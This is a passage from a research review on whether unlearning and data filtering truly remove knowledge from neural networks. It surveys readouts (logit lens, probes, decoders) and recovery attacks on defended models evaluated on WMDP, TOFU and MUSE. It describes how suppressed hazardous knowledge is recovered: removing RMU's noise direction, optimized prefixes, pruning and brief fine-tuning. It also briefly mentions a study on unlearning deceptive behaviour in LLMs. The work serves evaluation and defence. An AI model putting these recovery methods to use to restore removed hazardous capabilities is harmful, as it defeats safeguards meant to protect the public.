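For some uses, recognition is the only capability that matters. If a developer removes a person from a face-recognition network and a new head can identify that person again, the defense has failed, however we describe the information in the features.

It is less clear what these results imply for language models, because forgotten facts could be harder to read out than forgotten classes. A photograph of a cat contains the evidence that it shows a cat, and the network only has to preserve enough of that evidence for a linear map to detect. Erasing a class from the features means discarding visible differences between images, some of which the network needs to recognize the retained classes. But the question "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" doesn't contain its answer, so the model has to supply 1889 from its weights. If unlearning prevents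 the layers from retrieving it, the hidden state may hold nothing for a readout to find.

A linear probe only picks one class from a fixed list. A network whose features separate soufflés from omelettes doesn't necessarily contain a recipe for either. To write a recipe, a language model has to generate hundreds of tokens, feeding each back through its layers so that later steps fit the earlier ones. Answering the WMDP questions is closer to naming a class than to writing a recipe, so a readout could raise a model's score on them without restoring its ability to explain an answer.

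## Reading suppressed knowledge from the layers of language models

A readout can find a fact, such as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, only if the layers below the readout have already retrieved that fact. It therefore tests what the model computes for a particular input, which may be less than what its weights store. Researchers use three kinds of readout, each of which gives the user more freedom than the one before.

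### The model's own head on an earlier layer

The simplest readout, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's own head to the hidden state of an earlier layer k instead of the last one:

```
ordinary output of a 32-layer model:   scores = Head(h_32)
logit lens at layer k:                 scores = Head(h_k)
```

On a WMDP question, the highest-scoring answer letter again counts as the model's answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described the technique in 2020. Patil, Hase and Bansal brought it into research on deletion in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023). They found traces of supposedly deleted facts in the hidden states of intermediate layers.

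A high score from the logit lens is unusually clear evidence that the model knows the answers, because the user supplies no examples and adjusts no weights that could have added them. A low score is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because an earlier layer may represent the answer in a form that the head was never trained to use. Suppose layer 3 of a small network represents cats as (0, 2) and dogs as (0, −2), layer 4 moves the second number to the first position, and the head uses only the first number. The head then separates the animals perfectly after layer 4 but gives both the same scores after layer 3, even though a newly trained readout could easily separate them there.

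Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, applied the logit lens to three defended versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the published RMU model. RMU had pushed its hidden states on hazardous text toward a large random vector. They made the second with NPO (negative preference optimization), which lowers the probability of selected answers relative to the original model. They trained the third with DPO (direct preference optimization) to prefer a refusal to the correct answer, as a comparison with ordinary safety training.

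The three models' own outputs scored between 27.9% and 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions, but the logit lens at its best layer scored 48.2% on the DPO model, 38.6% on the NPO model and 31.8% on the RMU model. (The paper's text gives 56% for DPO, but its results table gives 48.2%.) The original model scored 64.4% by its own output and 66.2% through the lens, which began to produce correct answers at layer 19.

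The DPO result fits the idea that refusal training leaves the answer inside the model and diverts the output in the last layers. The RMU result is close to a failure, especially because reporting the best layer slightly inflates the readout's score. If 32 layers each guessed independently on the 1,273 biology questions, the best would average about 27.5%, compared with 25% for a single layer. Real layers are far from independent, so picking the best one probably adds less than this.

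### A linear probe on the answer letters

Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, had already tried a readout with trained weights. They were concerned that a model might retain knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs, for example because it had only learned to refuse. So they trained linear probes on the hidden states at every layer of RMU models to choose among the four answer letters. They used half of the biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing.

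The probes scored only slightly above chance in both subjects and at both model sizes tested. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU changes the model enough to prevent recall and "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially."

A probe cannot score well on the separate test questions by memorizing answers, but the training set is small, at about 636 questions for biology, half of the total. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a four-way probe has 16,388 trained parameters, enough to fit 636 examples perfectly even if the hidden states are pure noise. Such a probe may miss a real but faint signal, so a score near chance is stronger evidence that the signal is absent if the same probe does well on the original model.

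A probe of this kind also depends heavily on the layers below it. Finding the right letter requires comparing each option with what the model knows about the question, which a linear map can't do by itself. The probe therefore succeeds only at a layer where the model has mostly computed an answer. Some unlearned models still compute one. According to Łucki and colleagues, Lynch and colleagues (2024) extracted knowledge at comparable rates from original and unlearned models by probing their hidden states.

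### Why both readouts missed what RMU left behind

RMU changes three layers in the first quarter of the model, but the original Zephyr doesn't produce its answers until about layer 19. The hidden states before the changed layers are intact but don't contain an answer yet, and after those layers the noise disrupts the computation that would produce one. A readout could therefore stay near chance at every layer even if the later layers had kept all their knowledge.

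Łucki and colleagues tested this by removing the noise while the model ran. They collected hidden states from the original and the unlearned model on the same hazardous questions and took the difference between the two averages at each layer. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction r. They then subtracted from each hidden state h whatever part of it lay along r:

```
h_clean  =  h − (h·r)·r
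```

The weights and the rest of each hidden state stay fixed. A two-number example suggests why this could work. The first number carries the noise, and the second carries something the later layers need. Many language models rescale a hidden state to a standard length before processing it, so if the first number is very large, the second becomes negligible.

```
                      hidden state     rescaled to length 1
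original model        (0.5, 2)         (0.24, 0.97)
unlearned model       (40, 2)          (1.00, 0.05)
direction removed     (0, 2)           (0, 1)
```

With the direction removed, the RMU model scored 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. Calculating r this way requires the original model, which a developer may never release. Łucki and colleagues still reached 52.5% to 54.6% without it, by comparing the unlearned model's hidden states on hazardous text with its hidden states on harmless text.

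They also used six questions to optimize a prefix, a string of text placed before the question, and then applied it to the whole benchmark. Other tests changed the weights. The table gives biology scores in percent.

| Method | Weights | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fixed | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimized prefix | fixed | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Direction removed | fixed | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
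| Pruning (deleting selected weights) | changed | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | changed | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The two methods with fixed weights, which add no layer and train no readout, show that the biology knowledge was still in the RMU model's weights, since subtracting one direction per layer cannot supply facts about biology. The near-chance readouts could not settle this. The fine-tuning result also supports this conclusion because the ten examples came from material chosen not to overlap with the hazardous text. Li and colleagues were right that the answers had gone from the hidden states, but wrong to infer that RMU does more than hide the knowledge.

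The logit lens recovered more knowledge from the NPO model than from the RMU model, but removing a direction recovered far less from it, 45.1% compared with 64.7%. Łucki and colleagues take NPO's resistance across their tests as a sign of deeper unlearning. However, NPO also reduced general ability more. The NPO model scored 52.1% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 57.1% for the RMU model and 58.1% for the original.

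The prefixes that raised the RMU model's multiple-choice score most did not necessarily restore its ability to converse. With some prefixes, the model could hold a conversation again and respond to the benchmark's questions, but it often answered incorrectly and with too much confidence.

### A decoder that writes out the answer

A multiple-choice readout has only four possible outputs. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained readouts that produce text. For each layer of an unlearned model, they made a decoder with the same shape as the model's head and started it from the head's weights. They then trained the decoder to predict the words of correct answers from that layer's hidden states. With q for the question, a_t for token t of the answer and h_k for the frozen hidden state at layer k, the loss is

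```
sum over t of  −log P_decoder( a_t | h_k(q, a_1 … a_(t−1)) )
```

Only the answer tokens count toward the loss. To write 1889 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year, the decoder picks one token, and the frozen layers run again with that token added to their input:

```
question           → frozen layers 1 to k → decoder → "18"
question + "18"    → frozen layers 1 to k → decoder → "89"
```

The layers above k are not used. At each step the decoder is a single linear map, like a probe, but Reisizadeh and colleagues call this method a strictly stronger measure of leakage than a classifier. Its extra power comes from having the whole vocabulary as output, starting from the head's weights, and running the frozen layers again after every token. The decoder is also very large, with 131 million weights for Llama-2-7B, where it maps 4,096 numbers to 32,000 tokens.

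They used 80% of each set of questions to train the decoders and 20% to test them, on three benchmarks:

- TOFU asks about fictitious authors. Developers first teach a model the invented facts and then make it forget some of them, here the answers to 400 questions about 20 authors. No model could know these facts from ordinary pre-training. A second language model judges whether an answer implies the correct one.
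- MUSE-News tests BBC news articles in two ways. One compares the model's continuation of an article with the real text, and the other checks 100 short factual answers for the right keywords.
- For the WMDP biology questions, they removed the wrong options and asked for the answer in words. A language model then graded each response by how much hazardous knowledge it contained.

Besides NPO and RMU, the tests covered SimNPO, a simplified NPO, and GradDiff, which raises the loss on the text to forget and lowers it on the rest. The tests on MUSE also included SURE, designed to survive compression of the weights, and SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

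One MUSE question is about the year in which, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The NPO model's own output was 2004, SimNPO's was 2000, and SAM's was 2001 with a remark that the article gives 2002. A decoder at layer 28 of 32 produced 2005 for all three models.

On TOFU, too, more of the removed knowledge could be read from the hidden states of almost every unlearned model than from its output. On the MUSE facts, decoders on the last few layers recovered more than the model's output did for all five methods. The results were most striking on the MUSE articles, where models unlearned with NPO, SURE or SAM reproduced almost none of the removed text, but decoders at several layers still recovered a substantial amount of it.

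The output scores cast some doubt on the claim that these models appear to have forgotten. The table gives these scores, which don't involve a decoder, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Best of 64" means the evaluator samples 64 answers to each question and keeps the most revealing one.

| Test | Original | GradDiff | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | SURE | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 26.7 | 22.4 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 17.4 | | |
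| TOFU, best of 64 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 96.7 | | |
| MUSE articles | 56.3 | 22.5 | 0.3 | 13.9 | | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MUSE facts | 63.7 | 53.4 | 41.3 | 47.1 | | 38.7 | 42.3 |
| MUSE, best of 64 | 96.4 | 93.2 | 90.9 | 92.0 | | 88.7 | 83.3 |

On TOFU, the original model answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly, and unlearning lowered that by 4 to 11 points. With 64 attempts, every unlearned model still revealed most of the answers, and the RMU model revealed more than the original. Anyone who can sample these models repeatedly therefore doesn't need a decoder. The decoder results matter most for the MUSE articles, where three methods had reduced what the ordinary output revealed to zero or nearly zero.

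Small test sets limit the precision of these results. The MUSE test set is a fifth of 100 facts, or 20 questions, so each question changes the score by five percentage points. TOFU leaves 80 test questions, but it has 20 questions about each invented author, and a random split would put about 16 of them in the training set. A decoder could then learn an author's nationality or genre from those 16 and use it to answer the other four.

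In the same paper's relearning tests, the GradDiff and SimNPO models scored 73.2 and 78.9 on the MUSE articles after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the removed news text. The original model scored only 56.3, so the fine-tuned models must have learned some of the text from the new training. Decoders have fewer weights to adjust than a whole model, but they also train on removed material, so separating old knowledge from new requires a control model whose original training did not include that material.

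### How the output and the hidden state can disagree

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model can keep information in its last hidden state while its output reveals almost none of it. The proof relies on the fact that the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving the hidden state along some direction v raises all the scores equally, the output doesn't depend on the position along v.

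Let ε measure how far the head's response to v departs from a perfectly equal shift. For each possible answer, let μ be the average position along v, and let τ² be the variance of the random variation around it. Under their assumptions, including that this variation is normally distributed and independent of the answer, they obtain

```
information about the answer in the hidden state  ≥  ½·log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)
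information about the answer in the next token    ≤  ε²·Var(μ)
```

N is the entropy power of μ, which equals the variance if μ is normally distributed. Suppose μ is normal with variance 3, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01. The hidden state then contains at least ½·log 4 = 0.69 nats (one bit) of information, while the next token carries at most 0.0003 nats. A developer could make ε smaller by changing only the head, which would leave the information in the hidden state unchanged.

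This proves that such models can exist, but not that NPO or RMU produces one. The lower bound is also weak when the answers come from a finite list, such as the letters A to D, which matters here. In that case N(μ) is zero, and the bound guarantees only that the information is not negative. The evidence for real models therefore comes from the measurements.

### Free text and multiple choice rank RMU differently

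On the standard multiple-choice test, RMU looks like the best of the unlearning methods in the decoder study, with a biology score of 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Free-text decoders reversed this order, recovering substantially more knowledge from the RMU model than from the other two. The written answers of the GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO models were graded near zero, but decoders still recovered a substantial amount from their hidden states.

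Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to how easily a method can make a model fail a multiple-choice test. The method only has to disturb the ranking of four tokens at a single position, and it can do so without affecting the information the model needs to write an answer. This explanation is plausible and fits what Łucki and colleagues found when they removed a direction from the RMU model.

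But the decoders differ from Li and colleagues' linear probes in more than their output. The decoders started from the model's trained head, while the probes had to learn the four answer letters from scratch. The decoders also had about 1,000 biology questions for training, compared with about 636 for the probes. The probes' prompts included four answer options, while the decoders' prompts contained only the question. Łucki and colleagues observed that once a hazardous term triggers RMU's noise, the noise distorts the hidden states of all later tokens. Answer options add words that could trigger it, so the free-text prompts may have produced less noise. Nobody seems to have run a four-letter probe and a decoder on identical prompts.

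Scores on written answers are also harder to interpret, because they have no known baseline for guessing like the 25% on four-option questions. A decoder trained on a thousand biology answers will at least learn to write in their style, and a graded scale may give it partial credit for that alone.

### Capabilities that return only with further training

Fine-tuning recovers a capability more reliably than any method that leaves the weights unchanged. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the chat version of Llama-3-8B. Of the six attacks that tamper with the model, two perturb the input vectors or hidden states, one prunes weights and three fine-tune the model. The table gives WMDP biology scores in percent for the best version of each unlearned model.

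| Defense | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

All eight defenses failed to some extent, and six lost nearly all their gains. TAR held up best, but its model could barely converse, which makes it weak evidence for robust unlearning. It scored 0.12 on a conversation test with a floor of 0.1, while the undefended model scored 0.78.

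The fine-tuning attacks were especially effective, but some used text from the set that the developer had wanted the model to forget, so part of the recovered score may be new learning. When Che and colleagues analyzed which attacks succeeded on which models, they found that the two strongest fine-tuning attacks formed a separate group from the prompt attacks and the other tampering attacks. A defense's performance against methods that leave the weights fixed therefore may not reliably predict how well it will withstand fine-tuning.

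The clearest failures without weight updates come from Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They made the model Yi-6B process 100 unlearning requests one after another. Each request used gradient ascent, which trains a model to get chosen text wrong, on abstracts of scientific papers and on computer code. The model collapsed, and then one round of fine-tuning on the forgotten text brought it back:

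| Accuracy (%) | Original | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten text | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| Other text | 65.5 | 6.2 | 64.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.6 | 0.0 | 39.9 |

The last row is the most informative because a short round of training on abstracts and code can hardly teach a model to solve school mathematics problems, so that ability must have survived in the weights while the model scored zero. Xu and colleagues report that specially written prompts, jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and compression of the weights all failed to recover anything from models that had collapsed like this. They attribute these failures to hidden states that had lost the necessary structure, which only a change to the weights could restore.

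Fine-tuning also failed when the learning rate during unlearning was six times higher. Accuracy stayed at 2.1% on the forgotten text and at zero on mathematics. That model may really have lost the knowledge, along with its other abilities.

Xu and colleagues did not test a trained readout, and their analysis gives reasons to expect either success or failure. If the hidden states have collapsed, they no longer contain the information a readout needs. But the analysis also found that small changes near the head can ruin a model's scores while leaving its internal features intact, in which case a readout on an earlier layer should work. Their collapsed models are also unlike anything a developer would release, since they can't do simple arithmetic.

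Readouts can also wrongly suggest that a suppressed behavior has survived. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained two models to stop deceiving users when the prompt pressured them to. Probes could still detect the pressure from the hidden states. This is expected, because the pressure is in the prompt and an honest model has to read it too. A successful probe for something already in the input is therefore weak evidence that the behavior survived.

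### How often readouts have worked

The table below lists the readout results for language models. "Own output" is the defended model's score through its own head, and "readout" is the score through the logit lens, probe or decoder. The multiple-choice rows show percentages for Zephyr-7B. An asterisk marks free-text results, which use different models and scoring methods and can't be compared with the multiple-choice rows or with other benchmarks.

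| Defense | Readout | Test | Layer | Own output | Readout | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | linear probe | WMDP biology | all | 31.2 | slightly above chance | 25 |
| RMU | linear probe | WMDP cybersecurity | all | 28.2 | slightly above chance | 25 |
| RMU | logit lens | WMDP biology | best | 29.9 | 31.8 | 25 |
| NPO | logit lens | WMDP biology | best | 29.5 | 38.6 | 25 |
| DPO (refusal) | logit lens | WMDP biology | best | 27.9 | 48.2 | 25 |
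| RMU | logit lens | WMDP cybersecurity | best | 27.7 | 30.0 | 25 |
| NPO | logit lens | WMDP cybersecurity | best | 32.7 | 29.6 | 25 |
| DPO (refusal) | logit lens | WMDP cybersecurity | best | 33.5 | 39.2 | 25 |
| NPO, SimNPO, RMU* | decoder | TOFU | intermediate | 15.6 to 18.6 | higher for almost all | unknown |
| NPO, SURE, SAM* | decoder | MUSE articles | several | 0.0 to 0.3 | much higher | unknown |
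| GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM* | decoder | MUSE facts | last few | 38.7 to 53.4 | higher for all | unknown |
| GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO* | decoder | WMDP biology, free text | intermediate | near 0 | much higher | unknown |

The logit-lens readout beat the model's own output by more than five points in both rows for the refusal-trained model, but in only one of the four rows for the two unlearning methods. Linear probes recovered next to nothing from RMU. Decoders beat the output for nearly every method, but without a chance level or a never-trained control, the size of that advantage has no clear meaning. All the multiple-choice rows come from versions of a single 7-billion-parameter model, so the counts can't serve as a success rate for readouts in general.

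## Telling surviving knowledge from newly learned knowledge

Suppose a defended model no longer gives the year the Eiffel Tower opened, and someone trains an adapter on other questions about famous buildings. The model then answers 1889. The year may have remained in the weights, or the training questions may have stated or implied it. The model may also have picked it using general knowledge that no defense targeted, for example because the other options were 1689, 1789 and 1989 and the tower is made of iron.

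A developer has reason to care which explanation is right, even if a user who only wants the answer does not. If the year was in the weights, unlearning failed. If the year came from the training questions, the user already had it. If general knowledge was enough, the developer could have prevented the recovery only by making the model worse at ordinary history.

### Testing on facts the training data do not imply

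One way to check that a model's answers did not come from the training data is to test it on facts that the data neither contain nor imply. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, randomly split the facts that a model was supposed to forget into a training set T (628 questions) and a validation set V (157 questions). The developer unlearns both sets. The attacker then trains the model on T and is scored only on V. If the facts are independent, training on T cannot teach the model the answers in V, so a higher score on V means that the training has made hidden facts accessible again.

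Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean to remove a fact completely. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and that all the training text said so. If an unlearning method removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the usual randomness of training. With θ for the weights after the original training, U for the unlearning method and Y for the correct answer, the condition is

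```
I( U(θ) ; Y )  =  0
```

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can measure it directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a stand-in.

They tested Llama-3-8B on four collections of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions grouped by subject, WMDP questions, and invented birth years of invented people. Many WMDP questions overlap or test the same skill, so they kept only 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (the GradDiff of the decoder study) and training on random wrong answers. The main result is a ratio:

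```
recovery rate  =  accuracy on V, unlearned model after training on T
                  ──────────────────────────────────────────────────
                  accuracy on V, original model after training on T
```

Unlearning had hidden, rather than removed, most of the knowledge in the three collections that the model had learned in its original training. The recovery rate for these collections was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had not greatly reduced the model's other abilities.

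The recovery rate does not subtract the 25% score expected from guessing. If the original model scored 65% and the unlearned one 57.2%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but subtracting 25 points from each score would lower it to 80.5%. Without this correction, a model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate of 38%. The lower the rate, the more the correction changes it.

Llama could not have seen the invented birth years before, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. The model from before that step serves as a control that had not been taught them. After training on T, this control scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above guessing, so learning the birth years in T helped little in predicting those in V.

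Two of the unlearning methods did well here, with recovery rates below 35% for gradient difference and for wrong answers, but the rate for RMU was still high. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of about 35%, close to the never-trained model's score. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. They warn that tests on such facts can overestimate how well an unlearning method works. The same caution applies to TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors.

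In an earlier version of the experiment, training on T seemed to recover the unlearned information, the opposite of the later result. But a few names appeared more than once in the data with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and wrong-answer training disappeared.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birth years. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, but the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Training on T brought accuracy back to 83%.

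The evidence is weaker for WMDP, where Deeb and Roger had no comparison model that had never been trained on the facts. Correct WMDP answers tend to be longer than wrong ones, and a model can learn that pattern from T and use it on V. Because the original model gets the same training, the pattern would raise both models' scores and push the ratio toward 100%. This objection applies less to the historical years, where every option is a four-digit number, and recovery was high there too.

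A low recovery rate would not prove that the information is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, exposing the facts in T might not expose those in V. The design also does not work for skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others, so no split makes the two sets independent.

### Random labels and random networks

A readout can also score highly by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. Such a probe may use grammatical information in the hidden states, or it may only have learned to identify each word and memorized its usual tag.

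To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of the 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary, so "tower" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appears. They then trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. Since these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

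| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network with 1,000 hidden units can memorize nearly any tags it is given, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

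The control requires the same words to appear in both the training and the test text, but benchmark questions usually appear only once. If an evaluator gave each WMDP question a random letter, a probe of any size would score about 25% on new questions, and the control would be uninformative. A better version randomizes something the questions have in common. On TOFU, an evaluator could assign each invented author a random nationality and see whether the readout learns it from 16 of the questions about that author and applies it to the other four.

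*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes separate hidden states associated with success on a question from those associated with failure. A probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the text and predicting the average success rate there, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, preserving each position's success rate. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 main probes scored higher than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

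*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes random-label controls because random tags, unlike natural language, make a fairly trivial task that a pure memorizer solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the hidden states come from a randomly initialized model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the features as well as the probe, and subtracting it may remove some of what the researcher wants to measure. The control remains in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats low selectivity as inconclusive rather than as proof that the information is missing.

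As another control, the evaluator fits the same readout to a copy of the model with fresh random weights. Random layers still pass on a scrambled version of the input, and a large readout may learn the task from that alone. If the readout scores as well on the random copy as on the defended model, its success is not evidence that the defended model retained knowledge from its training.

Beating the random network is only weak evidence of surviving knowledge, though, because any model trained on ordinary text has useful features for words and topics. A readout on such a model would do better than one on random layers even if the model had never seen a hazardous document.

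### The never-trained control

A comparison model can account for general features only if it has them too. The never-trained control has them because it has the same design as the original model and the same training, without the hazardous material.

An invented example shows the calculation:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Defended, with the new readout | 60% |
| Never trained on the hazardous data, with the same readout | 40% |

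The original model's advantage over the never-trained one is 65 − 40 = 25 points. The defended model has 60 − 40 = 20 of those points, so 80% of the advantage came back:

```
share returned  =  (defended − never-trained) / (original − never-trained)
                =  (60 − 40) / (65 − 40)  =  80%
```

Dividing 60 by 65 would give 92%, and subtracting only the 25% guessing rate from both numbers first would give 87.5%. Both figures include 15 points as recovered knowledge, even though the never-trained model also scored 15 points above guessing.

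Ideally, the original model also gets the new readout. If that raised its score from 65% to 70%, the share returned would fall to 20/30, or 67%. A ratio of small differences is also imprecise. If each score in the example came from 500 questions with independent errors, the 95% margin around the 80% share would be about 22 percentage points either way. When the original model barely outperforms the never-trained model, the ratio is not useful.

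The formula assumes that both models learn equally well from the new training. Unlearning may have damaged the defended model so that it learns more slowly, in which case the result understates how much knowledge was left. A never-trained model that learns more slowly or quickly also distorts the result, as the experiments with rescaled weights showed.

### Classes that a network never saw

Never-trained controls are practical for image classifiers because researchers can retrain a small network without one class. In Gao and colleagues' test of class unlearning, a new probe scored 94% on the original network and 77% on networks retrained without the class.

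With those figures, the formula gives 92% for SalUn, 91% for Random-label and 49% for UNSIR, although UNSIR's raw probe accuracy was just seven points lower. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD scored below 77%, which makes their shares negative. Their features separate the forgotten class less well than those of a network never trained on that class, so these methods must have damaged something that training on the other classes normally produces.

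Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, studied high scores on classes missing from training, such as the 77% score, in 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes. They retrained each network without the forgotten classes, froze it, and fitted a linear probe using labeled images of all the classes. In one test, with ResNet-18 and the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the probe correctly classified 75.50% of images from the forgotten classes. On a randomly initialized network, the figure was 4.61%, so training the probe does not explain the high score by itself.

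Recognition of the missing classes was higher where the original model was more accurate on the remaining classes. It also rose during retraining, as the network improved on the classes it was learning. A network that has learned to tell dogs, horses and deer apart has features for ears, fur and body shape, and a probe trained on some labeled cat pictures can use those features to recognize cats.

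Cai and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition service that deletes a person on request but keeps releasing face features. Someone with photographs of that person can still train a classifier on the features to recognize them, even if the service removed the influence of the deleted images by retraining its network without them. The team designed ERASE, which changes the released features instead.

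Because of the link with accuracy, the baseline for these tests will rise as models improve. If a readout recovers 70% from a weak network, much of that may be specific to the forgotten class, whereas 70% from a strong network could be what the readout would get from any network of that quality.

### Language models trained on filtered data

A language model never trained on the knowledge in question costs much more. The training runs for *Deep Ignorance* were part of a computing contract worth $476,000, and the models are small by current standards. They are valuable as controls because O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions with the same design, settings and total amount of text (550 billion tokens).

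A language model extracted keywords from 15,231 papers on the targeted topics to build the filter's list of specialist terms, and 6,178 terms remained after checks. The list flagged 98% of the targeted papers in a test set. But when the test set also included web documents, fewer than half of the flagged documents were on the targeted topics. The filter therefore also removed a lot of harmless biology. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

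They scored the models in two ways designed to limit guessing. One test used the 868 multiple-choice questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The other used 1,076 questions and had the model rate each possible answer separately, so it could not compare the options. The table gives percentages before any recovery training.

| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
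|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

When the answers were rated separately, the strictly filtered model scored at the level of guessing. But both filtered models still scored well above 25% on multiple choice, which could be due to general biology knowledge, leftover patterns in the options, or documents that the filter missed.

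For the recovery test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on papers from the collection behind the WMDP questions. Training covered 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. Two runs changed all the weights and two trained LoRA adapters. O'Brien and colleagues report that every model's score improved, but that the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one at the end.

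They claim only that filtering provides resistance, and do not expect it to withstand unlimited amounts of good data. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think finding suitable text may be harder. Making the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000.

In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), co-author Stephen Casper went further, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, since the scores rose with training. Rosati and colleagues use mutual information to explain why. If a developer removes a dataset completely, the weights contain no information about that dataset, but harmless text and general features can still support the task. Their rescaling experiment also changed how quickly the filtered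 model learned, which makes the gap between the models harder to attribute to missing knowledge alone.

### Using the filtered models as controls

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, an unlearning method, to the unfiltered model. It trains adapters that push the model's hidden states on hazardous text away from their original direction. Their study therefore includes all three kinds of model in the formula: an original, a defended version of it, and models that never saw most of the hazardous data.

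The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's score after a small part of the recovery training. The filtered models never reached that score, even though they trained on the same papers for much longer. The papers alone were evidently not enough to bring a model of this size and design to that score, so most of the circuit-broken model's recovery must have come from knowledge it already had.

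In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues left biology out of the recovery data and fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous topics. The circuit-broken model's biology score rose quickly, but the filtered models' scores did not change. This rise is stronger evidence of surviving knowledge because the Wikipedia text contained almost nothing that could have taught the answers. Łucki and colleagues similarly found that ten harmless examples restored most of an RMU model's score.

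The filtered models are imperfect controls because the strict filter also removed harmless biology, which may make a model slower to learn any biology, including from the recovery papers. If so, their final scores would be lower than those of a model that had missed only the hazardous text, and the comparison would exaggerate how much of the circuit-broken model's recovery was old knowledge. The small effect on general knowledge scores suggests that the damage was limited, but those scores cover many subjects besides biology.

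The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is also narrow. Before recovery training, it was 7.6 points for the strict filter on the multiple-choice test, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points if the two scores are treated as independent. When the answers were rated separately, it was 11.9 points, plus or minus about 3.9. With these models, an evaluator would have trouble telling whether a readout recovers 60% or 90% of the missing knowledge. Larger models with higher scores would make better controls, but someone would have to pay to train each one twice.

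### Scores that rise without the knowledge

Two other results show why a control is needed even when the recovery method looks incapable of teaching facts.

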